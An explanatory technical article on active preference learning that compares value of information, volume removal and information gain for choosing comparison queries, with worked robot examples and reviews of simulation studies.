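# Information gain, volume removal and value of information in active preference learning

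## What makes one question to a user worth more than another?

In active preference learning, a machine learns what a person wants by asking which of two possible behaviours is better. It uses each answer to revise its estimate of the person's preferences and choose the next pair. Roboticists use the method to fit a robot's movements to its owner, and designers of recommender systems use it to learn a new customer's taste. Each question is called a *query*, and much of the research concerns how to choose it.

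A programmer can also tell a machine what to do by writing the scoring rule by hand, or the owner can demonstrate the task, but both are harder than they sound. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people steered a robot arm from a keyboard. Many struggled, and a robot that learned from their demonstrations alone often did not even reach for its target. Comparing two clips is easier, but each comparison yields only one either/or answer. In the same trial, the system took about 45 seconds to produce each query, a wait that several participants disliked. Each participant answered only 15 queries, so few could be wasted.

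The standard measure of a question's worth in decision theory is its *value of information*, which is how much the asker can expect the answer to improve a later decision. Many working systems instead use a *proxy*, a score that takes less computation. The usual proxies are *volume removal*, which favours the query whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability, and *information gain*, which favours the query whose answer is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robotics paper from October 2026, still uses information gain. Whether a proxy picks the same questions as value of information depends on how the learning problem is set up, as an example with one household robot can show.

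### Behaviours, features and reward weights

Suppose the robot puts away dishes. A behaviour (roboticists say *trajectory*) is one complete movement, such as from the dishwasher to the cupboard. The designers describe each behaviour by a few numbers, called *features*, such as average speed, distance from the stove and height above the counter. People have preferences about these features. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), seven participants wanted the robot's hand further from the stove the hotter the stove was. One wanted a gap of at least half the countertop's width whenever the stove was on, and another imagined a circle around the stove and did not much care where the hand went outside it.

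The *reward* is a single number that says how good a behaviour is for this person. The usual assumption makes it a weighted sum of the features:

R(b) = w₁φ₁(b) + w₂φ₂(b) + … + wₖφₖ(b)

Here b is a behaviour, φ₁(b) to φₖ(b) are its features, and the *reward weights* w measure how much the person cares about each feature. We know the features but not the weights.

A weighted sum can fit the participant with the circle, whose reward does not rise steadily with distance, if a designer adds a feature that equals 1 inside the circle and 0 outside. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends linear rewards because the features themselves can be arbitrarily complicated. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) objects that designers must specify the relevant features before deployment, which is often unrealistic in a changing human environment. One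 participant in the stove study made an exception for when the robot was holding a spatula, which few designers would have anticipated.

Because the weights are unknown, the system starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities over the possible weights before the user answers any questions. Bıyık and colleagues normally spread the prior evenly over all weight vectors of length at most 1, and narrow it with one or two demonstrations when they have them. In recommender systems, the prior typically comes from earlier customers, as Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*.

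### How an answer changes the probabilities

People make mistakes when they choose, so the system needs a *choice model*: a probability for each answer, given the reward weights and the two options. The most common model is

P(person picks A) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and roboticists describe the person as Boltzmann-rational or "noisily rational". The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing through by the numerator gives 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)])), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards, multiplied by β. When β is 0, the person chooses at random. With a gap of 1, the person picks the better option 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

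As the gap shrinks towards zero, the answer approaches a coin toss whatever the value of β. In an example from Bıyık and colleagues, a self-driving car has narrowed its owner's preferred merging speed to between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split that range in half, but only if the owner could tell the two speeds apart.

The model is an assumption about people, and researchers vary it. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, uses one β for comparisons and another for demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives each feature its own coefficient on each query, assuming that a person attends to some features of a clip and overlooks others.

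After an answer, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the system's probabilities over reward weights given the answers so far:

posterior(w) ∝ P(answer | query, w) × prior(w)

The system multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the chance that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, an owner might be hurried or cautious, with equal probability at the start. A hurried owner puts weight 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance from the stove, and a cautious owner has the two weights the other way round. Behaviour A scores 1 for speed and 0 for clearance, and behaviour B scores 0 for speed and 1 for clearance. The hurried owner's reward is therefore 0.6 higher for A, and the cautious owner's is 0.6 higher for B. With β at 2, the hurried owner picks A 77% of the time and the cautious owner 23%. An answer of A therefore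 raises the probability that the owner is hurried from 50% to 77%, and a second answer of A would raise it to 92%. This second update assumes that the person judges each query afresh, so that once the weights are fixed, earlier queries don't affect the answer.

### Uncertainty in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is. To compute it in bits, one multiplies each probability p by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

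H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its outcome is usually no surprise, and a two-headed coin has 0. Four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits, the same as two fair coins. A choice between two options can therefore supply at most 1 bit, which is why Bıyık and colleagues describe comparisons as far less informative than demonstrations.

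Entropy is easy to use. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) computes the entropy of its probabilities over its human partner's possible goals, and asks a question whenever the entropy exceeds a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and falls over time. But entropy doesn't depend on payoffs, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit whether the prize is a biscuit or a house.

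### Value of information

Decision theory starts from payoffs, and Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) treated the value of information as an increase in expected utility. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) expressed it as a price, using the example of how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, the two measures always rank sources of information in the same order within a single decision if utility is linear or exponential in the payoff. In preference learning, the reward already serves as the utility, so researchers use the increase in expected utility directly.

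For a query Q with possible answers a, the definition is

VOI(Q) = Σₐ P(a) · max_b E[R(b) | a] − max_b E[R(b)]

To calculate a question's value of information, the system takes each possible answer in turn, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule as if the user had given that answer, and finds the highest expected reward that any behaviour would then have. It averages these rewards, weighting each by the current probability of its answer. It then subtracts the highest expected reward that any behaviour has now.

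If the reward is linear, a behaviour's expected reward is its reward under the average weights, so an answer changes the decision only if it moves the average enough to make a different behaviour the best. A question's value is never negative, because at worst the system does what it would have done without the answer, and the value is then zero. The upper limit is the value of perfect information, according to lecture notes for *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions.

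The formula leaves out the cost of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts that cost separately, and *When Should a Failing Robot Ask* (2026) gives a numerical example. A robot that has failed at a task can either carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first consult a human, who is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's own diagnoses are right 40% of the time, acting has an average cost of 7.0 units and asking 5.4, so it should ask. If they are right 80% of the time, acting has an average cost of 3.0 and asking 4.8, so it should act. Both figures for asking include 3 units for the question itself. An answer is worth more when the asker would do worse without it. Leaving out those 3 units, the same question to the same human would save 4.6 units when the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, but only 1.2 when they are right 80% of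 the time.

How much a question burdens the user can be hard to measure. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that ask about their owners' belongings, one participant said they were already working with the next objects while the robot was still asking about an earlier one.

Researchers use volume removal and information gain as proxies for value of information because both need only the probability of each answer under a sample of possible reward weights. Value of information requires a list of behaviours from which the system will choose, and a robot has no such list if it is learning its owner's preferences for rooms and tasks that nobody has specified yet. Value of information also requires a new optimisation for every possible answer to every candidate query, to find the best behaviour given that answer. A catalogue of 1,000 items contains 499,500 pairs, each with two possible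 answers. Vendrov and colleagues, who work on catalogues with millions of items, call the full search computationally prohibitive. For a robot, each optimisation may itself be a motion-planning problem.

Some papers have since blurred the distinction between information gain and value of information. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses information gain as its "estimated value of information", and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes the two as similar. Other papers keep them separate. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) gives each its own formula, and *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) writes out value of information in full for a robot that asks which of two actions is better. The distinction matters because the two scores can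 rank questions differently even in a very small problem.

### Three queries for four possible owners

Suppose the dish-carrying robot has four equally likely possible owners, one for each combination of two preferences. An owner wants the robot to move either fast or slow, and to keep either a large or a small distance from the stove. The robot's route to the cupboard never goes near the stove, so the robot only has to choose its speed. It gets a reward of 1 if it matches the owner's speed preference and 0 otherwise. If it asks no questions, its expected reward is 0.5.

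It can ask one of three queries:

- Query 1 shows two clips of a robot passing a stove, one with a wide berth and one with a narrow berth. The owner's choice reveals the stove trait with certainty.
- Query 2 shows a fast clip and a slow clip. The owner picks the clip that matches their speed preference 80% of the time. (In the choice model, with a reward gap of 1, that means a β of about 1.39.)
- Query 3 shows the same clip twice.

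| Query and answer | Fast, wide | Fast, narrow | Slow, wide | Slow, narrow | Best expected payoff | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No query | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | – |
| Query 1, "wide" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Query 2, "fast" | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Query 3, either clip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 | 0 |

The answers not in the table mirror the ones shown and give the same payoffs. Query 1 rules out two of the four owners, but the remaining two still disagree about speed, so the robot is no better able to choose a speed. Query 2 rules out no owners, but it is the only one of the three queries with any value, because the robot can follow the answer and be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. Query 3 changes none of the probabilities. A perfectly reliable answer about speed would be worth 0.5, so Query 2 provides three fifths of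 the possible gain.

The value of 0.3 depends on the prior and the payoffs. If the robot initially assigned a probability p between 0.5 and 0.8 to its owner liking speed, Query 2 would be worth 0.8 − p. Above 0.8, the query would be worth nothing, because the robot would choose "fast" even if the owner answered "slow". If the payoff for a match were 10 instead of 1, every value in the table would be ten times as large, but the entropies would not change.

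The definition also accounts for only the next query. Suppose the robot asks Query 2 and gets the answer "fast", which gives it an expected payoff of 0.8. Assuming answers are independent, asking Query 2 again has a value of zero, because a second "fast" would confirm the plan and a "slow" would leave the two speeds equally good choices. Yet asking it twice more would raise the expected payoff to 0.896, since the robot could go with the majority of three answers. *Greedy selection*, which chooses each query for its immediate score, misses such gains. Most systems still use it, including those that rely on the proxies, because finding the best adaptive sequence of queries is in general NP-hard, as Bıyık and colleagues note, and no known fast method works in every case.

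## Why can volume removal choose a question with two identical options?

Volume removal gives all three queries in the dish-carrying example the same score, even the one that shows the same clip twice. The method comes from a rule that makes sense for people who never make mistakes.

### Halving the version space

If an owner always picks the better clip, the answer "A" means R(A) is at least as high as R(B), so the system can discard every set of reward weights that makes R(A) lower. The remaining weights, those consistent with every answer so far, form the *version space*, which Bıyık calls the feasible set. With a linear reward, each answer cuts this space along a flat surface through the origin, and the system keeps one side.

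A query that splits the version space in half removes half of it whatever the answer. If a query splits it 90 to 10, and all the weight vectors in it are equally likely, the answer has a 10% chance of removing 90% of the space and a 90% chance of removing 10%, so it removes 18% on average. Ten even splits leave 1/1,024 of the original space. With only two features, that is enough to fix the direction of the weight vector to within about a third of a degree. The direction determines which of two behaviours is better, since doubling all the weights changes no preference. With many features, a small volume is a less reliable sign that the best behaviour is known, because the version space can be a long sliver where the weights at each end still give different best behaviours.

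With hard cuts, one wrong answer permanently discards the true weights. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) interprets many Bayesian query methods as versions of this cutting and reports that they are highly vulnerable to false answers without built-in protection.

### A softer cut

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, replaced the cut with a discount. Their system applies Bayes' rule without the final rescaling, so each candidate w keeps only part of its probability, and the result is the *unnormalised posterior*. It adds up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation that sets out the same method at length, writes the objective as

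max over queries of min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where E is an average over the system's current probabilities for w. The first term is the volume that the answer A would remove, and the second is the volume that B would remove. The system therefore looks for the query whose less helpful answer removes the most.

In the driving version, a query consists of starting positions for the owner's car and one other car, a series of movements for the other car, and two alternative series of movements for the owner's car. The system generates all of these from scratch by continuous optimisation. It computes the averages using a sample of weights drawn from its current probabilities.

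The sampling relies on those probabilities being *log-concave*, which means that their logarithm never curves upwards and so has no separate peaks. Multiplying two log-concave functions gives another, so the property survives every answer, and fast methods exist for sampling from such functions. The Bradley–Terry model already qualifies, but the sampler starts from the peak, and finding the peak would take a separate optimisation. Sadigh therefore replaced P(A | w) with a simpler function of similar shape:

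min(1, exp[R(A) − R(B)])

It equals 1 for weights that agree with answer A and decreases exponentially for weights that disagree. It always reaches its maximum at w = 0, so the sampler can start there.

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated driver with hidden weights for five features: keeping away from the edges of the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The test measured success by the average cosine similarity between the system's sampled weights and the hidden ones, which starts at 0 and reaches 1 when they point the same way. One baseline drew two weight vectors at random from the current probabilities and showed the best trajectory for each. The other used volume removal but searched a fixed list of queries instead of composing new ones. Sadigh's system beat both in paired tests, with t(1999) = 122.379 against the first and t(1999) = 35.39 against the second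 (p < .0001 for each). Because a t statistic grows with the number of measurements, dividing by the square root of the 2,000 pairs gives the average advantages, about 2.7 and 0.8 standard deviations, so choosing queries actively mattered much more than composing them. After 200 queries, the estimates had settled close to the true weights.

In a smaller study, people answered 10 queries each and then rated the resulting driving, which they preferred to driving based on altered weights. But the weights learned for most of them were very similar, so the study did not show that the method could personalise a car. Sadigh attributes this to the features and the simulator.

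### What the score measures

A short derivation shows that the volume removal objective depends on much less than how each candidate w would answer.

1. Let b(w) be the current probability of w, and let p_q be the system's forecast that the person will pick option q. The forecast is the average of P(q | w) over all w, weighted by b(w).
2. If the person picks q, each w keeps b(w) × P(q | w). Adding this up over all w gives p_q, so the answer removes 1 − p_q.
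3. The person picks q with probability p_q, so the expected volume removed is Σ p_q(1 − p_q).
4. The forecasts add up to 1, so this equals 1 − Σ p_q².

With two options, the expected volume removed is 2p_A(1 − p_A), and Sadigh's worst-case objective is min(p_A, 1 − p_A). Both increase as the forecast p_A approaches 50%, so they rank two-option queries in the same order. Sadigh's proof also uses this fact.

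The score now depends on the candidate weights only through the forecasts, so two queries with the same forecasts get the same score, even if individual candidate weights give very different answer probabilities for the two queries. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) compares the method to uncertainty sampling, in which a system asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict. An answer may be unpredictable because the system does not yet know the person's preferences or because the person cannot decide, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

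With K options, Σ(p_q − 1/K)² equals Σp_q² − 1/K. A sum of squares cannot be negative, so Σp_q² is at least 1/K and the score is at most 1 − 1/K. The score reaches that maximum only when every forecast is exactly 1/K.

Now suppose the K options are copies of one clip. They have the same reward whatever w is, so the choice model assigns each a probability of 1/K for every w. The forecasts are therefore also 1/K, and the score reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/K. But any answer reduces the probability of every candidate w by the same fraction, so after rescaling, the posterior is identical to the prior. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) presents this result as a theorem.

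The dish-carrying robot shows where the volume goes. Each row below gives the probability that each owner keeps before rescaling:

| Query and answer | Fast, wide | Fast, narrow | Slow, wide | Slow, narrow | Volume removed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| Query 1 (stove), "wide" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Query 2 (speed), "fast" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
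| Query 3 (same clip twice), either | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 |

The opposite answers also remove 0.5. Bıyık and Sadigh describe volume removal as based on a query's expected value of information, but here it gives the one valuable query the same score as two worthless ones.

A question about two different clips can at best tie with a question about two identical ones. If the robot starts out 60% sure that its owner likes speed, it gives the answer "fast" to Query 2 a probability of 56%, and the query's score drops to 0.493. Two identical clips still score 0.5, so volume removal chooses them, even though Query 2 has a value of information of 0.2 and the identical clips have none.

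### Close calls and easy calls

A programmer could forbid questions with two identical options, but near-duplicates are harder to exclude. In another example from Bıyık and colleagues, a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move when it reaches for a plate, and it treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the person's favourite. It may ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. If the person never errs, the answer rules out exactly half the range.

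Volume removal gives a score of 0.5 both to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second and to a choice between 2 and 8. Both pairs have a midpoint of 5, so the robot forecasts an even split between the answers. But the robot learns much more from the second question. Suppose that the reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from the person's favourite speed, and that β is 1. A person whose favourite is 7 picks 5.1 over 4.9 with a probability of only 55%, but picks 8 over 2 with a probability of 98%. The answer "5.1" therefore raises the probability that the favourite is above 5 from 50% to about 55%, while the answer "8" raises it to about 93%.

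Bıyık and colleagues make the same point with two abstract questions. In Question A, every candidate w picks each option with 50% probability, so the question is impossible to answer well and the answer reveals nothing. In Question B, half of the candidates almost certainly pick the first option and the other half almost certainly pick the second, so the question is easy and one answer rules out half of the candidates. Averaged over the candidates, the forecast is 50% for each option in both questions, so both reach the maximum volume removal score of 0.5.

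This pair also shows a slip in the printed proof of the theorem. The proof squares each candidate's answer probabilities and then averages them, whereas the derivation above averages first and then squares. The order makes no difference for Question A, but for Question B each candidate's squared probabilities add up to almost 1, so the printed expression comes to about 0, which contradicts the paper's statement that both questions are optimal. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for computing the score from samples uses the right order, and the theorem holds with it. The 2019 version of the theorem called identical options "the" global solution. Bıyık and colleagues corrected this to "a" global solution in the 2020 journal version, since questions like B tie with them.

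### Why the method worked anyway

Sadigh's objective allows the two clips to be identical, because the constraint only requires two feasible trajectories in the same setting, and these can be the same trajectory. The method still learned the simulated driver's weights well.

Bıyık and colleagues think volume removal works in practice partly because its score is hard to maximise. The score has several peaks across the cars' possible movements, so a search that climbs from a random start often stops at a lower peak, where the query may be far more informative than the highest-scoring one. Sadigh had instead regarded local peaks as a handicap. When the program could choose feature differences directly, without having to find movements that produced them, composing queries no longer beat searching a list. Sadigh explained this by saying that a list search doesn't get stuck at local peaks.

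The simpler function that Sadigh introduced for sampling may also have helped. The dissertation uses the same symbol for it as for the function in the objective. If a program also computes the score with it, identical clips score 0, because exp(0) is 1 and no candidate loses anything. If half of the candidates favour A by some gap in reward and the other half favour B by the same gap, the volume removed is 0.32 for a gap of 1 and 0.48 for a gap of 3, so clearer questions score higher. The identical-options theorem does not apply here, because it needs answer probabilities that add up to 1, and the simpler function's values do not.

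Later systems searched a limited pool of queries. Bıyık and Sadigh wanted to generate queries ten at a time, but found that continuous optimisation could fill a batch with near-copies of one query, so they sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and scored only those. A pool built from random movements is very unlikely to contain a pair of identical trajectories, but it can contain pairs that are very similar. In their diagram of the selection process, the top-scoring queries cluster around the centre of the space of feature differences, where the two options have the most in common. Bıyık and Sadigh treated this clustering as redundancy within a batch and spread the queries out. In the 2019 study, which used a pool of the same size, volume removal still gave people several pairs that they could not tell apart.

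### Adding an "About Equal" answer

One remedy is to let people say that they see no real difference. Bıyık and colleagues use a choice model with an extra number, δ, for the smallest difference that a person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[δ + R(B) − R(A)])

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

P(B) has the same form as P(A), with the two rewards swapped. When δ is 0, the third answer never occurs and the model reduces to the usual one.

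With three possible answers, the highest possible score is 2/3, and a query reaches it only if each answer has a predicted probability of one third. Bıyık and colleagues set δ to 1. For two identical clips, the answers then have probabilities of 27%, 27% and 46%. This gives a score of 0.642, which is below the maximum, so identical clips are no longer optimal.

The margin is small and depends on δ. If δ is ln 2 (about 0.69), identical clips get each answer exactly a third of the time and are optimal again. The extra answer also doesn't help easy questions like Question B. Almost nobody would answer "About Equal" to it, so its score stays at about 0.5. The system would now choose the identical clips over Question B, whereas the two were tied before the change.

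Even so, offering "About Equal" as a third answer improved volume removal in simulations and reduced the number of wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that volume removal improved partly because there were fewer wrong answers and partly because the "About Equal" answers themselves provide information.

### What the guarantee covers

Part of volume removal's appeal is its mathematical guarantee. Sadigh proved that greedy selection removes, in l queries, at least 1 − exp(−l/k) of the volume that the best adaptive plan removes in k queries. This means it removes at least 63% as much volume as the best plan with the same number of queries, and at least 95% as much with three times as many. The proof assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the system updates its probabilities with the same model, not with the simpler function. It also ignores errors from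 sampling and from stopping at a local peak. Bıyık and Sadigh extended the guarantee to batches, but only by assuming that a single query in each batch removes any volume, so with batches of ten, the same guarantee requires ten times as many queries.

The guarantee depends on *adaptive submodularity*, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a query never grows as more answers come in. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) notes that common scores in active reward learning lack this property. Volume removal has it because the unnormalised probability of each w can only shrink, which leaves less for later queries to remove.

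When answers are noiseless, the remaining volume is the volume of the version space, so a guarantee about removing volume is also a guarantee about ruling out wrong weights. With noisy answers, this no longer holds. Each query that shows the same clip as both options removes half of the remaining volume, so ten such queries remove 99.9% of it.

Asking about two identical clips ten times removes as much volume on average as any plan of ten two-option queries can. Ten two-option queries have 1,024 possible sequences of answers, and the volume left after any sequence equals the probability that the system gave that sequence at the start. The expected volume left is therefore the sum of the squares of these 1,024 probabilities, which is at least 1/1,024. Identical clips reach this minimum because they make every sequence equally likely, but the answers leave the posterior equal to the prior.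 Bıyık and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a bound on unnormalised volume gives little information about learning performance.

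## How does information gain lead to easier questions?

Volume removal counts the probability removed even when an answer lowers every candidate w's unnormalised probability by the same proportion, so a pair of identical clips can get the top score. Information gain compares the system's probabilities before the answer with those after it, once Bayes' rule has rescaled them to sum to 1. If the answer doesn't change these probabilities, the gain is zero, however much unnormalised volume it removes.

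In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proposed replacing volume removal with information gain, arguing that it produces questions people can answer easily. Information gain favors easy questions because of the choice model, not because the score includes a separate bonus for ease. Writing the formula in a second way shows how the choice model has this effect.

### Two ways to write the same score

The definition is the expected fall in entropy about the reward weights:

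IG(Q) = H(w) − Σₐ P(a) · H(w | a)

H(w) is the entropy of the system's current probabilities, H(w | a) is the entropy after answer a, and P(a) is the system's forecast that the person will give that answer. The same number also equals

IG(Q) = H(a) − E[H(a | w)]

Here H(a) is the *forecast entropy*, which measures how unsure the system is about the person's answer. E[H(a | w)] is the *choice entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if a particular candidate w were known to be correct, averaged over all the candidates.

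The two formulas agree because of Bayes' rule:

1. If the person gives answer a, the probability of w changes from P(w) to P(w | a). The expected fall in entropy is the average of log₂[P(w | a) / P(w)] over all combinations of weights and answers.
2. Bayes' rule says that P(w | a) / P(w) = P(a | w) / P(a). In other words, an answer raises the probability of a candidate w by the same factor by which that w raises the probability of the answer.
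3. The score is therefore also the average of log₂[P(a | w) / P(a)], which splits into the average of −log₂ P(a) and the average of log₂ P(a | w). The former is the forecast entropy, and the latter is the choice entropy with its sign reversed.

Choice entropy measures the person's own uncertainty, to the extent that the choice model is accurate. Once the weights are fixed, the answer is unpredictable only because the person doesn't always pick the better option. With β at 1, the choice entropy is 1 bit if the two clips are equally good, 0.84 bits if their rewards differ by 1, and 0.02 bits if they differ by 6. Information gain is high when the system cannot predict the answer but the person would have little doubt about it.

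All three queries for the dish-carrying robot have the same forecast entropy, so only the choice entropy separates them:

| Query | Forecast entropy (bits) | Choice entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Volume removed | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 (stove) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Query 2 (speed) | 1 | 0.722 | 0.278 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Query 3 (same clip twice) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

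This order differs from the order by value of information, which puts the speed query first and gives the stove query nothing.

The definition gives the same results. The robot starts with 2 bits of entropy about its owner. A reliable answer about the stove leaves 1 bit, and the answer "fast" leaves 1.722 bits.

### Close calls lose their appeal

In the plate-reaching example, volume removal could not distinguish a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second from a choice between 2 and 8. Both questions have a forecast entropy of 1 bit, but under the same assumptions as before, the choice entropy is 0.993 bits for the first and 0.24 bits for the second. The information gain is therefore 0.007 bits for the first question and 0.76 bits for the second, about a hundred times as much.

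The same subtraction gives different scores to the two abstract questions that tied under volume removal. Question A scores 1 − 1 = 0 because both answers are equally likely under every candidate w. Question B scores almost 1 because one answer is almost certain under half of the candidates, and the other answer is almost certain under the rest.

However, an easy question can have zero information gain. If every candidate w picks a safe drive over a crash 99% of the time, the question is very easy, but the forecast entropy and the choice entropy are both 0.08 bits, so the gain is zero. A hard question can still have the highest gain if no easier one distinguishes between the remaining candidates.

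### Where the two formulas came from

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the information-theoretic approach to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It appealed because a learner could choose its observations without knowing what decision they would serve. In 1992, David MacKay applied the idea to choosing training data for a machine learning model, using the expected fall in the entropy of the model's parameters.

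The definition is hard to compute directly. With many parameters, the entropy of the posterior is usually intractable, because a grid over the parameters grows exponentially with their number and entropy estimates from random samples tend to be biased. MacKay and others therefore calculated the entropy of a simpler approximation to the posterior, such as a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The definition also requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question, so 500,000 two-option queries require a million posteriors.

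Houlsby and colleagues avoided both problems by computing the entropy of the answers instead. An answer to a two-option query has only two possible values, however many parameters the model has, and both parts of the second formula use only the current posterior. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects questions on which individual candidates make confident predictions but disagree.

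They also explained why forecast entropy alone is not enough. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, selects the question whose answer is least predictable. This works when all measurements are equally noisy, because the noise then lowers every question's score by the same amount. When the noise varies from question to question, as it does in choices between two options, Houlsby and colleagues report that this method can keep selecting borderline cases.

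Volume removal has the same flaw. It ranks two-option queries in the same order as forecast entropy, which is information gain without the choice entropy term.

### Computing the score from samples

Bıyık and colleagues estimate information gain from a sample of M weight vectors, w₁ to w_M:

IG(Q) ≈ (1/M) Σₘ Σₐ P(a | wₘ) · log₂[P(a | wₘ) / p(a)]

where p(a) is the average of P(a | wₘ) over the sample. As an algorithm:

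1. Draw M weight vectors from the current posterior.
2. For each candidate query, use the choice model to compute the probability of each answer under each sampled vector.
3. Average these probabilities over the sample to get the forecast for each answer.
4. Divide each probability from step 2 by the forecast for the same answer, take the base-2 logarithm, and multiply the result by the probability itself.
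5. Add up these products over the answers and average the totals over the sample.
6. Ask the query with the highest score.

In the dish-carrying example, the four owners can serve as the sample. For Query 2, each owner gives one answer with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2, and the forecast for each answer is 0.5. Each owner therefore contributes 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits.

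Volume removal uses the same first three steps, then squares the forecasts, adds them up and subtracts the total from 1. For a query with K options and M sampled vectors, both methods compute K × M answer probabilities, and information gain also computes one logarithm for each. Information gain therefore takes the same order of computation as volume removal, but it lacks volume removal's guarantee for greedy selection. With 100 sampled vectors and a pool of 500,000 pairs, either method computes 100 million probabilities to choose one question.

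If the options are identical, all sampled vectors agree on the probability of each answer, so each probability equals its forecast. Every logarithm is then log₂ 1 = 0, and the score is exactly zero even in a small sample. No query can score lower, because the average of several sets of answer probabilities never has less entropy than the sets have on average. Identical options, which get the best possible score under volume removal, therefore get the worst possible score under information gain.

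Identical clips also give zero information gain when people can answer "About Equal", whatever the value of δ, the smallest difference that a person can perceive. With δ at 1, the forecast entropy is 1.53 bits, more than any two-answer question can have, but the choice entropy is also 1.53 bits.

### Simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores in four simulated environments:

- a *linear dynamical system*, an abstract control problem with six state variables and three controls
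- *Driver*, in which a car shares a road with another vehicle
- *Tosser*, in which a robot throws a capsule-shaped object towards baskets, with features such as its height and its number of flips
- *Fetch*, in which a robot arm reaches for a goal among obstacles.

The experiment used 100 simulated users, each with a randomly drawn weight vector of length 1. The users answered according to the same choice model the system assumed. Each method chose its questions from a pool of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories. In one version users had to pick a trajectory, and in the other they could also answer "About Equal".

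Learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in every environment, with or without the third answer. It was still faster when the researchers composed queries by continuous optimisation instead of choosing them from a pool, so the choice of pool does not explain the result. They ran this check in every environment except Fetch, where it would have taken too long.

It also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the trajectory with the lower reward. The table gives the average number per simulated user:

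| Environment | Information gain: wrong | Volume removal: wrong | Information gain with third answer: wrong / "About Equal" | Volume removal with third answer: wrong / "About Equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2.8 | 6.0 | 1.1 / 6.3 | 2.8 / 11.4 |
| Driver | 3.5 | 5.3 | 1.7 / 9.0 | 2.2 / 11.0 |
| Tosser | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.3 / 8.8 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Fetch | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.6 / 9.1 | 2.1 / 11.3 |

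When users had to pick a trajectory, information gain reduced wrong answers by 31% (Fetch) to 53% (the linear system). The difference was largest in the early queries. Early on, the candidates still predict different answers even when the trajectories differ greatly, so an easy question can also be informative. Later, the remaining candidates predict the same answers to those easy questions, and only closer comparisons have unpredictable answers.

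Information gain leads to easier questions than volume removal does, mostly because volume removal favors near-ties and information gain does not. Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than pairs picked at random.

Two further tests concerned the "About Equal" answer. In one, the algorithm discarded every such answer and removed the query from the pool. Learning slowed in Driver, Tosser and Fetch, so the answers themselves were informative there, but it barely changed in the linear system. In the other test, each simulated user had a different δ between 0 and 2, which the algorithm had to learn along with the weights. It still learned faster when users could answer "About Equal" than when they couldn't.

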